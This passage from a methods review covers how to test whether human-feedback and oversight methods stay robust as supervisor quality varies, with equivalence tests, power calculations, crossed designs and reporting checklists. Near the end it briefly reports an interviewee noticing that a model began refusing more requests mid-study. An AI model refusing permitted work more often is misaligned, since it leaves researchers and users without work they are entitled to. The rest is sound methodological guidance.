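To show that two groups of supervisors get similar results, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, Δ, for the largest difference that would be too small to matter. *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the two hypotheses: the averages differ by at least Δ in either direction, or they differ by less. Researchers start by assuming the first and try to reject it, so the burden of proof falls on the claim of similarity. A small, noisy experiment makes that claim harder to establish, whereas in an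 ordinary test it makes it easier to report no difference.

The standard procedure is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of +Δ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference of −Δ or less. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. They do not need to correct for running two tests, because the difference cannot be above +Δ and below −Δ at once, so at most one test can wrongly succeed. With each test at the 5% level, the procedure is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

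*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether a small model's audio adjustments sounded as good to people as those of a larger one, GPT-4o mini. The equivalence margin was 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The average ratings differed by 0.115 points, with a 90% interval of 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the models count as equivalent. It is also entirely above zero, which suggests a small but real difference. A study can therefore find evidence of a difference, of equivalence, of both or of neither.

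For Hug-DRL, the 90% interval for the difference between practised and untrained supervisors runs from about 0.15 to 0.39. The groups would count as equivalent only if the equivalence margin were above 0.39, or about 2.5 standard deviations.

Equivalence tests with useful margins need many more people. If each group has n people and rewards are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference. For an 80% chance that the whole interval falls inside the margin when there is no real difference, researchers must allow another 1.282 standard errors for luck. With a margin of 0.5, this gives

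(1.645 + 1.282) × √(2/n) = 0.5

and so n is about 70 per group. Halving the margin to 0.25 quadruples this to about 275.

Few researchers who train robots with human supervisors could recruit 140 people for one comparison. They can still report the confidence interval, which shows how large a difference is compatible with the data. They can also run a Bayesian test, as Knox and colleagues did with their Tetris players, to compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference.

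The margin also matters, because a wide one makes almost any method look robust. Researchers should set it before they see the data and base it on what the system is for, since a drop in reward that nobody would notice in a game could mean more collisions for a self-driving car.

Researchers misread null results well beyond robot learning. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined findings of "no effect" from several large replication projects. In one original paper, the researchers had interpreted two statistically significant effects as null. A direct comparison of Wu and colleagues' two groups would also have been statistically significant.

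### Subgroups in a study of 16 people

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor made a similar inference about demographic groups. Their 16 participants compared clips of a swinging pole. Before people give any feedback, their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels each one with the lowest possible reward and trains a reward model on them. The agent then practises briefly so that the first clips people compare show something other than aimless movement.

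Seven people supervised agents on a task in which a pole swings up from a fixed point, and 12 on a task in which the pole hangs from a moving cart. Three people did both tasks. For each task, Muslimani and Taylor compared SDP's results by gender, age, education and background in computer science. They measured learning by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster or ends up performing better. The p-values for this measure ranged from 0.085 to 0.794, and Muslimani and Taylor concluded that SDP works well whatever the supervisor's background.

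The averages are less reassuring. On the cart task, people with a bachelor's degree or higher averaged 11,045, while those with only a high school diploma averaged 6,248, which is 43% lower. This was the largest gap between any two groups on this measure, but it also had the highest p-value, 0.794. At most three people were in the high school group, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment is too small to show whether the method works equally well for both groups or half as well for people without degrees.

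The p-values are also hard to interpret. On the simpler task, the comparisons by education and by computer science background have nearly identical averages and error margins, probably because they split the seven people in the same way. Yet one has a p-value of 0.742 and the other 0.258. The two add up to 1, as they would if both tests were one-sided but in opposite directions.

A one-sided test checks only whether a particular group did better, so its p-value is high when that group did worse, however large the gap. If Muslimani and Taylor used such tests throughout, the p-value of 0.794 for education means they tested whether people without degrees did better. The two-sided value would be about 0.41, which is still far from significant but no longer looks like strong agreement between the groups.

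### A narrow range of supervisors

Even in a large study, researchers can wrongly conclude that supervisor quality doesn't matter if the supervisors are all about equally good. For example, a method might lose one point of performance for every percentage point drop in supervisor accuracy. If researchers compare supervisors who are 90% and 87% accurate, they will find a difference of three points and may call the method robust, even though it would lose 30 points if accuracy fell from 90% to 60%.

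Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring how far apart the groups are in quality. Wu and colleagues' results include a rough measure. The practised group earned much more reward than the untrained group when driving the car themselves, so those two groups did differ in skill. There is no such check for people with and without licences. Holding a licence may make little difference to how someone handles a simulator, in which case researchers can learn little about skill from the comparison.

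Preparing supervisors, like screening them, can reduce the variation among them before an experiment begins. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five university students supervised a driving agent. All had driving licences and video game experience, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row.

Removing outliers after an experiment narrows the range of people its results cover. In *InterPReT* (2026), people taught an agent to drive around a track, and most had little or no experience of developing AI. The researchers analysed 34 participants, whose agents had an average speed score of 49.3. Another participant's agent scored 7.3 and drove worse than a policy that always steered left. The researchers excluded this participant because the score was more than three standard deviations below the average.

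Including this person would have lowered the average only to 48.1, so the exclusion hardly affects a claim about typical users. It matters much more for a claim of robustness, because this was the one supervisor with whom the method clearly failed. A failure rate of one in 35 would matter to a company planning to sell the system to thousands of people.

Other researchers still treat poor guidance as a problem to solve. *AEGIS* (2025) notes that such driving methods assume people can correct the agent when necessary and will remain available throughout training. *ParkingWorld* (2026) describes a later method, SafeHIL-RL, that shares control between the person and the system to reduce the risk from unreliable human guidance.

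### The missing comparison between methods

Wu and colleagues present Hug-DRL as an improvement on earlier methods that usually need expert demonstrations. To support this, they would have to show that untrained supervisors reduce performance less with Hug-DRL than with a rival method. But both groups used Hug-DRL and only the practised group also used the two rivals, so the experiment shows which method is best for practised supervisors but not whether the methods differ in how much practice they need. With untrained supervisors, the rivals might lose either more or less than 0.27.

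The interaction effect is how much the difference between experts and novices changes from one method to the other. Estimating it requires results from both kinds of supervisor with both methods. Testing each method separately is not enough, because the difference may be significant for one method (p = 0.04) and not for the other (p = 0.06) even when it is almost the same size for both.

Muslimani and Taylor had the data for such a test. Every participant supervised one agent with SDP and another with PEBBLE, the existing method that SDP builds on. For each person, they could have subtracted PEBBLE's score from SDP's and then compared these differences between groups, but their published subgroup results cover only SDP. The gap between people with and without degrees might be unique to SDP, or it might be just as large with PEBBLE, in which case SDP would help both groups equally. With so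 few people in some groups, the test would have had little power, but it would at least have estimated how much SDP's advantage over PEBBLE differed between groups.

### What untrained supervisors did achieve

These studies provide better evidence for a more modest claim, that untrained people can be useful supervisors. In Wu and colleagues' rankings, all ten agents with untrained supervisors earned more reward than all ten with no supervisor, even when the researchers counted only the stretches that the agents drove themselves. This result supports the floor claim, that a method does at least as well with a poor supervisor as with none. However, for the main comparison, the paper's overview of its experiments lists an adjusted reward for the supervised runs and an unadjusted one for the standard runs. If the ranking mixed the two, the scoring could explain part of the gap.

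Silva and Gombolay's study with people provides similar evidence. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, wrote simple rules for two drones that had to follow wildfires. Scores were negative distances from the fires, so values closer to zero were better. Agents that started from these rules had a median score of −23 before training, compared with −87 for agents that started from random values. After training, the medians were −7.9 and −52. Both differences were significant. Silva and Gombolay also report that participants' experience with robots or strategy games did not affect how useful their rules were, but they give no test of this claim, and 15 people would be too few to rule out a large effect.

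Muslimani and Taylor's main result is also better supported than their subgroup comparisons. On both tasks, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE in either final performance or area under the learning curve. Each person supervised both methods, so differences between people could not give either method an advantage. The result is a good reason to prefer SDP over PEBBLE for supervisors like these participants.

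## Study designs that would test robustness to supervisor quality

To test a robustness claim, researchers need results for at least two methods at several levels of supervisor quality. Recruiting people for every kind of error would cost too much, and a simulation is only useful if it errs as people do. A practical programme therefore uses simulation to find out what is worth testing and people to test it:

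1. Run every method with simulated supervisors that make several kinds of error, each at several strengths.
2. Measure real supervisors on a separate test, so that their quality is a number and not a label.
3. Fit the simulation to some of these people and check that it predicts the results of others.
4. Compare the methods with people whose quality varies.

### Sweeping the simulated supervisors

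In a sweep, researchers train each method many times while raising one kind of error in steps. They usually flip labels at random, but RIME's results showed that a method can cope with random flips and still fail when errors follow a pattern. Bignold and colleagues list seven human characteristics to vary, including concept drift, where the adviser and the agent gradually come to pursue different goals. Most simulations omit concept drift. They also say that simulated users should vary as real ones do, including the occasional outlier.

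Researchers can give systematic bias an adjustable strength too. In a synthetic test in *ABC-Align* (2026), each option has 20 features, x, and its true reward is w·x, where w holds the weight of each feature. The biased teacher instead ranks options by

(w + μv)·x

where v is a random direction of length one that stays fixed for the whole trial. At μ = 0 the teacher is always right, and as μ grows it cares more about something irrelevant. Like the β of a Bradley-Terry teacher, μ means little until researchers convert it to an error rate. If v is at right angles to w, as a random direction in 20 dimensions nearly is, the teacher picks the worse option in a share of pairs equal to

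arctan(μ/|w|)/π

The weights in this test have a typical length |w| of about 4.5, so the teacher is wrong on about 7% of pairs at μ = 1 and 25% at μ = 4.5. Researchers could run a second teacher that makes the same number of mistakes at random. Any gap between the two learning curves would come from the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

The sweep should include rival methods. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) did this for SARA, a preference-learning method. SARA's returns stayed stable as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 20%, while some rivals' returns fell by up to 73% on particular datasets. But when errors were rare, some rivals beat SARA on particular datasets. A test at a single error rate could have favoured either SARA or a rival, so a paper should plot each method's performance across the full range of error rates, along with the performance of the same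 system with no supervisor.

Varying five traits one at a time, at five levels each, takes about 25 conditions per method, while testing every combination would take 3,125. Huang and colleagues, who varied one trait at a time, expect several faults together to do more harm than each does alone. A reasonable compromise is to run the single-trait sweeps and then a random sample of combinations. Researchers should also plot results at several points in training. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, a teacher's bias towards praise or criticism made little difference by the end of 2,000 episodes, but its effects varied much more in the first 250.

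The sweep shows which errors separate the methods, and those are the ones to measure in people.

### Measuring quality on a separate test

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) divided 455 people into experts and non-experts by their self-rated financial skill. The 115 experts rated themselves at or above a cut-off meant to capture the top 30%. This suits a study of how people who feel expert respond to advice, and the paper calls them "perceived experts". But the same person could be classed as a non-expert in a more confident sample, and nobody knows how accurate either group was.

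General tests of ability may not predict supervisors' accuracy well. Recchia and colleagues gave participants four tests of numeracy and reasoning, and none correlated more than weakly with accuracy on the main task. Testing people on a sample of the job itself is better. Huang and colleagues had everyone judge the same recorded robot runs for 20 minutes, so differences in accuracy and delay could not come from differences in the robot's behaviour. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) had 66 people solve two puzzles before the five in the main experiment, and used their scores on the first two to adjust for skill.

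A 20-comparison test of supervisors' accuracy can make a method look more robust than it is. Suppose supervisors' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance adds nearly as much spread to the test scores, so only about half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If researchers plot the agent's performance against these scores, the fitted line will be about half as steep as it should be. With 100 comparisons, about 85% of the variation is real and the slope is nearly right.

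The test should use different items from the main experiment and come before it, so that researchers can use the scores to balance the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring both subject expertise and skill with AI before assigning people to conditions, then randomising within each level. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI access affects human performance. One expected a complete novice to gain little from a chatbot but to do better after six months of learning to use it, so a single measurement of skill can go out of date.

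### Predicting results for new people

A simulation with enough adjustable settings can match almost any group after the fact. To find out whether it has captured anything general, researchers should fit it to some participants and predict the results of the rest. For each new person, they enter the measured accuracy, delay and bias into the simulation, run each method, and compare the predicted score ŷ with the actual score y. A standard summary is

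R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average score of the people used for fitting. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the simulation does no better than predicting the same score for everyone. Researchers comparing methods should also calculate it with y as the difference between a person's scores under two methods, since a simulation may predict who will do well without predicting which method suits them.

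Huang and colleagues fitted their model to 22 people but left testing with human teachers to later work. Some newer studies compare groups of simulated people with groups of real ones. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), four language models and three people carried out the same 36 tasks with AI assistants. Switching between the models changed the number of tasks each assistant completed by at most three, and the results were close to those with people. With people, the assistants' average success rates were 42.6%, 27.8%, 25.9% and 21.3%. The middle two differ by only two of 108 attempts, so the comparison supports the top assistant's position but not the full ranking. Three people are also too few to show how results vary from person to person.

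*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 people who worked with assistants in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most of the differences between types of people, especially in trust and attitudes to interruption. But they spoke to the assistant much more often than people did, perhaps because the software repeatedly prompted them to decide whether to speak. Such a simulation would overstate the performance of any method that depends on frequent comments. Researchers could adjust how often the simulated users speak to match half of the participants, then test the adjusted simulation against the other half.

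If the predictions fail, the sweep still shows how each algorithm responds to particular errors, but it is poor evidence of which algorithm will work best with people.

### How many people the comparison needs

The simplest comparison has two methods and two groups of supervisors, say experts and novices. The interaction effect is

I = (A_expert − A_novice) − (B_expert − B_novice)

where each term is an average score. An interaction of 0.5 standard deviations could mean that novices score 0.7 below experts with method A but only 0.2 below them with method B.

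Suppose that each person uses only one method. There are then four cells of n people, and each average has a variance of σ²/n. The variances add, so the standard error of I is 2σ/√n. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect d must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an interaction of d = 0.5 takes about 126 people per cell, or 504 in total. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) calculated that it needed 128 people to detect a difference of the same size between two groups. The ratio between these totals agrees with the rule in *Principles and Guidelines* that an interaction takes about four times the sample.

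In a crossed design, every supervisor uses both methods. The researchers subtract one of each person's scores from the other, which removes whatever makes that person good or bad with both. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), and the number of people in each group is

n = 4(1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With r = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the crossed design needs about 51 experts and 51 novices. Even at r = 0, it needs half as many people, because each person provides two scores.

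| Correlation between a person's two scores | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 252 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 52 |

Researchers often guess the correlation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) assumed 0.5 and concluded that 30 people were enough for its six conditions, but that calculation was for average differences between conditions, not for an interaction between condition and type of person. When supervisors train agents, chance variation between training runs lowers the correlation. If scores vary as much between repeated runs with one supervisor as between supervisors, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5. Where a method learns from stored labels, researchers can reduce this noise by averaging several runs per person.

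*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about what AI causes. This would raise the total number of people needed from 504 to about 850 if each person is assigned one method, and from 102 to about 170 in the crossed design.

### Learning, fatigue and order

The main risk of a crossed design is that using one method changes how a person uses the next, because people learn the task, get tired or carry over habits. Randomizing the order of the methods reduces this risk. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), participants spent 15 minutes getting used to a robot arm, then taught it to restock shelves with two methods in random order. The researchers limited repetitions because of time and tiredness. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) also used two different tasks, so that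 nobody solved the same problem twice. It randomly assigned programmers to four sequences, across which each condition came first as often as second and appeared equally often with each task.

Suppose practice adds four points to whichever method comes second. With half the people in each order, both methods gain two points on average and the comparison is fair. But if starting with A adds six points to B, while starting with B adds only two to A, B gains an unearned advantage of two points even though the order is balanced.

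The unearned advantage distorts the interaction only if it differs between experts and novices. It plausibly does, since novices have more to learn and may no longer be novices by the second half of a session.

Researchers can check for carryover between methods by analysing only the first method each person used. With 102 people, this leaves about 25 per cell, so the check can reliably detect only large interactions, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

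Using each person only once is safer when people cannot unlearn what the first condition teaches them. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and gave each a single case to judge, so that one debate could not influence the next. They first asked people what they believed and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The design therefore varies prior knowledge, which is one aspect of supervisor quality.

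Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Because each person judged only one case, the 19-point difference between the two changes is easy to test directly. The drawback is that 507 people provided only 507 decisions, compared with more than 75,000 from language models in the same paper.

### Changing supervisor quality by experiment

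Experts and novices differ in age, confidence, income and much else, so a comparison between them cannot show which difference matters. Wu and colleagues' practised drivers, for example, also had more driving licences and more experience of supervising agents. Researchers can instead change one aspect of quality themselves and assign people to each level at random. They have several ways to do this:

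- **Time limits.** Participants interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Three or four different limits would give a curve instead of a single contrast.
- **Withheld information.** Many debate experiments hide a text from the judge that the debaters can read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate can help in this setting by bringing evidence from the text to light. Hiding half of the text, or none, would turn this into a dial.
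- **Training.** *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) had people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. One group received feedback that took account of what they had meant to teach, another heard only whether the robot had learned something, and a third received no feedback.
- **Distraction.** Supervisors could remember a string of digits or answer messages while they work. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found mental load makes people more inclined to accept a machine's answer. That is indirect support, since the review did not cover scalable oversight.
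- **False expectations.** In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), prompted reviewers checked drafts of which 30% contained errors. When told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When told 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases instead of none. The reviewers were not people, but the same manipulation would be easy to try on people.

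Each manipulation of supervisor quality needs a check that it worked, and the separate quality test can provide one. If a time limit lowers accuracy on that test only from 85% to 83%, finding no effect in the main experiment is little evidence of robustness.

Most of these changes are reversible, so the same person can work with and without a time limit, but training can't be undone. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) had 26 people teach a robot arm before and after guidance from the learning algorithm, then measured how well their demonstrations worked on a related task. A before-and-after improvement could come from practice alone, so a study that uses training to vary supervisor quality also needs a group that practises without the training.

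Randomly assigning supervisors to conditions that impair their judgement, such as a time limit, can show that a change in supervision quality caused a change in results, but supervisors impaired artificially may make different errors from those who lack expertise. A surgeon in a hurry may skip a check, while a novice with plenty of time may make the check and misread it. An experiment with time limits therefore supports a claim of robustness to time pressure, but not to lack of expertise. To test both, researchers can recruit experts and novices and randomise the time limit within each group.

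### Supervisors and tasks in one analysis

When each supervisor works on several tasks, the results are not independent. A careful supervisor does better on all of them, and a hard task lowers everyone's score. A mixed model handles this by treating the supervisors and tasks in the study as samples from larger populations. For method M (coded −½ or ½) and measured quality Q, a suitable model is

y = β₀ + β₁M + β₂Q + β₃MQ + u + u′M + t + t′M + e

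Here u is how much better or worse a supervisor does than their measured quality predicts, and u′ is how much more or less they benefit from the method than it predicts. The terms t and t′ are the corresponding differences for the task, and e is the remaining noise. The coefficient of interest for robustness is β₃, the interaction between method and quality.

Many studies, including *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), use a simpler version with u and t but not u′ and t′. This version allows for some people being better overall and some questions being harder overall, but it assumes the method helps everyone equally, apart from differences measured in the model.

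Leaving out u′ can make an interaction estimate look far more precise than it is. Suppose 50 experts and 50 novices each do 20 tasks with each method, single results have a standard deviation of 20 points, and people's individual gains from the method have a standard deviation of 10. The correct standard error for the interaction is about 2.4 points. A model without u′ would give about 1.3, and adding tasks would shrink it further. But with 100 people, differences in their gains keep the true standard error above 2 however many tasks they do.

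Models with effects for each participant and question can be hard to fit. Recchia and colleagues preregistered such models, but these sometimes failed to converge or produced unreliable estimates. They published these results alongside those of simpler models. Each of their participants answered only four questions, so the data contained little information about any one person.

Researchers can find such problems in advance by simulating data and running the planned analysis on it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this with a model fitted to a pilot of 57 people. The researchers replaced the pilot's effect sizes with target values, simulated studies of 100 to 500 people and found that 300 would give more than 80% power for both the main effects and the interaction. They analysed data from 304 people. The required sample size depends on the target values, so a study would need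 more people if the true interaction were smaller than assumed.

Studies need many tasks as well as varied ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a significant average benefit when people used AI agents to help reproduce published results, with only five participants and 20 papers. The researchers acknowledge that this sample was too small to study whether agents help in some fields and not others.

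### Baselines, margins and the worst results

A robustness experiment should also run the system with no supervisor, to test the floor claim. If the supervisor checks a model's answers, the experiment should report the score for accepting every answer, as Recchia and colleagues did. Without these baselines, a method could look robust because its supervisors have no influence on the results.

How impressive a result looks can depend on the baseline. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared AI ratings, majority votes by people and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid's odds of a correct rating were about 1.5 times those of the AI alone, but about 6.5 times those of people alone.

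Before collecting data, researchers should preregister the range of supervisor quality, the main comparison and, if they plan to claim that results are flat across that range, the equivalence margin. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publishing hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before a run, along with any changes the plan allows. A preregistered plan can still contain mistakes, and Recchia and colleagues found logical errors in theirs and reported the corrections.

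Averages can hide a group that a method harms, so papers should also report a fixed low percentile, such as the score that 10% of supervisors fall below. This percentile can be compared between studies of different sizes, whereas the lowest score tends to drop as a study includes more people. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest score will be about 15 points below average among 10 people and 25 points below among 100.

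*Counting the Bandages* estimates that researchers need about 3/q cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate of a rare failure is below q. To show that fewer than 5% of such supervisors would produce a worse system than no supervisor, a study would therefore need about 60 supervisors, none of whom produces a worse system. A study of 15 supervisors with no failures could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 20%.

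### What a paper should report

Existing standards cover much of this. *Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines for randomised experiments on AI and human performance, which include testing interactions directly and reporting results with and without excluded participants. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, a report that compares a model with people should give the number of people, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the model's test. A report without a human comparison should explain why and justify another reference point.

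Papers often report even the basic details of their human evaluations poorly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 against 20 core criteria for human evaluation and found clear gaps, even though it gave credit for any information, however inadequate.

For a claim of robustness to supervisor quality, a paper should report at least:

- who the supervisors were, how many took part, and whom the researchers excluded and why;
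- the spread of their measured quality, and the length and content of the test;
- the range of quality and the margin to which the claim applies, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance;
- every method's results across that range, with a confidence interval for the interaction;
- a low percentile as well as the average, and the results with no supervisor or with simple deference;
- the settings of any simulated supervisor, and the exact version of any model involved.

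The last item matters because providers can update a model during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment.

### Cheaper designs and weaker claims

Few teams have the resources to run the whole programme. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, so some researchers could run a crossed design with 102 people. Online participants can work at the same time, but people who teach a physical robot usually take turns, so 102 sessions of 65 minutes each would occupy one robot for about 110 hours. Experts are also hard to recruit. One interviewee studying legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

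Results from human studies also go out of date. Another interviewee pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun such a study when reviewers ask about a newer model, because they would have to recruit a new group. This is a strong reason to test a simulation's predictions on people. If the simulation passes, researchers can rerun it whenever a new method appears.

Some researchers doubt that studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for studies of how AI changes what people can do, and recommends describing in detail how it changes their behaviour. This is good advice for discovering how supervision fails, since a few closely observed sessions may reveal errors that no simulation includes. But description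 alone cannot show that one method is less sensitive to supervisor quality than another, because that is a claim about the size of a difference.

A team with less money can run a smaller study and make a narrower claim:

| Design | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Simulated sweep of one method | The method tolerates these simulated errors up to a stated level |
| The same sweep with rivals | It tolerates them better than these rivals do |
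| Sweep whose predictions hold for new people | The advantage probably extends to similar people |
| About 26 people who each use both methods | One method is better on average for people like these, if the advantage is at least 0.5 standard deviations |
| Random assignment to time limits or training | The method is robust, or more robust than a rival, to that particular change |
| About 51 experts and 51 novices who each use both methods | One method depends less on expertise, if the interaction is at least 0.5 standard deviations |
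| Equivalence test across a measured range of quality | Results stay flat within the stated margin |

The figures of 26 and 51 assume a correlation of 0.6 and 80% power. An equivalence test usually needs the largest sample, because its margin should be smaller than any difference that would matter in practice.
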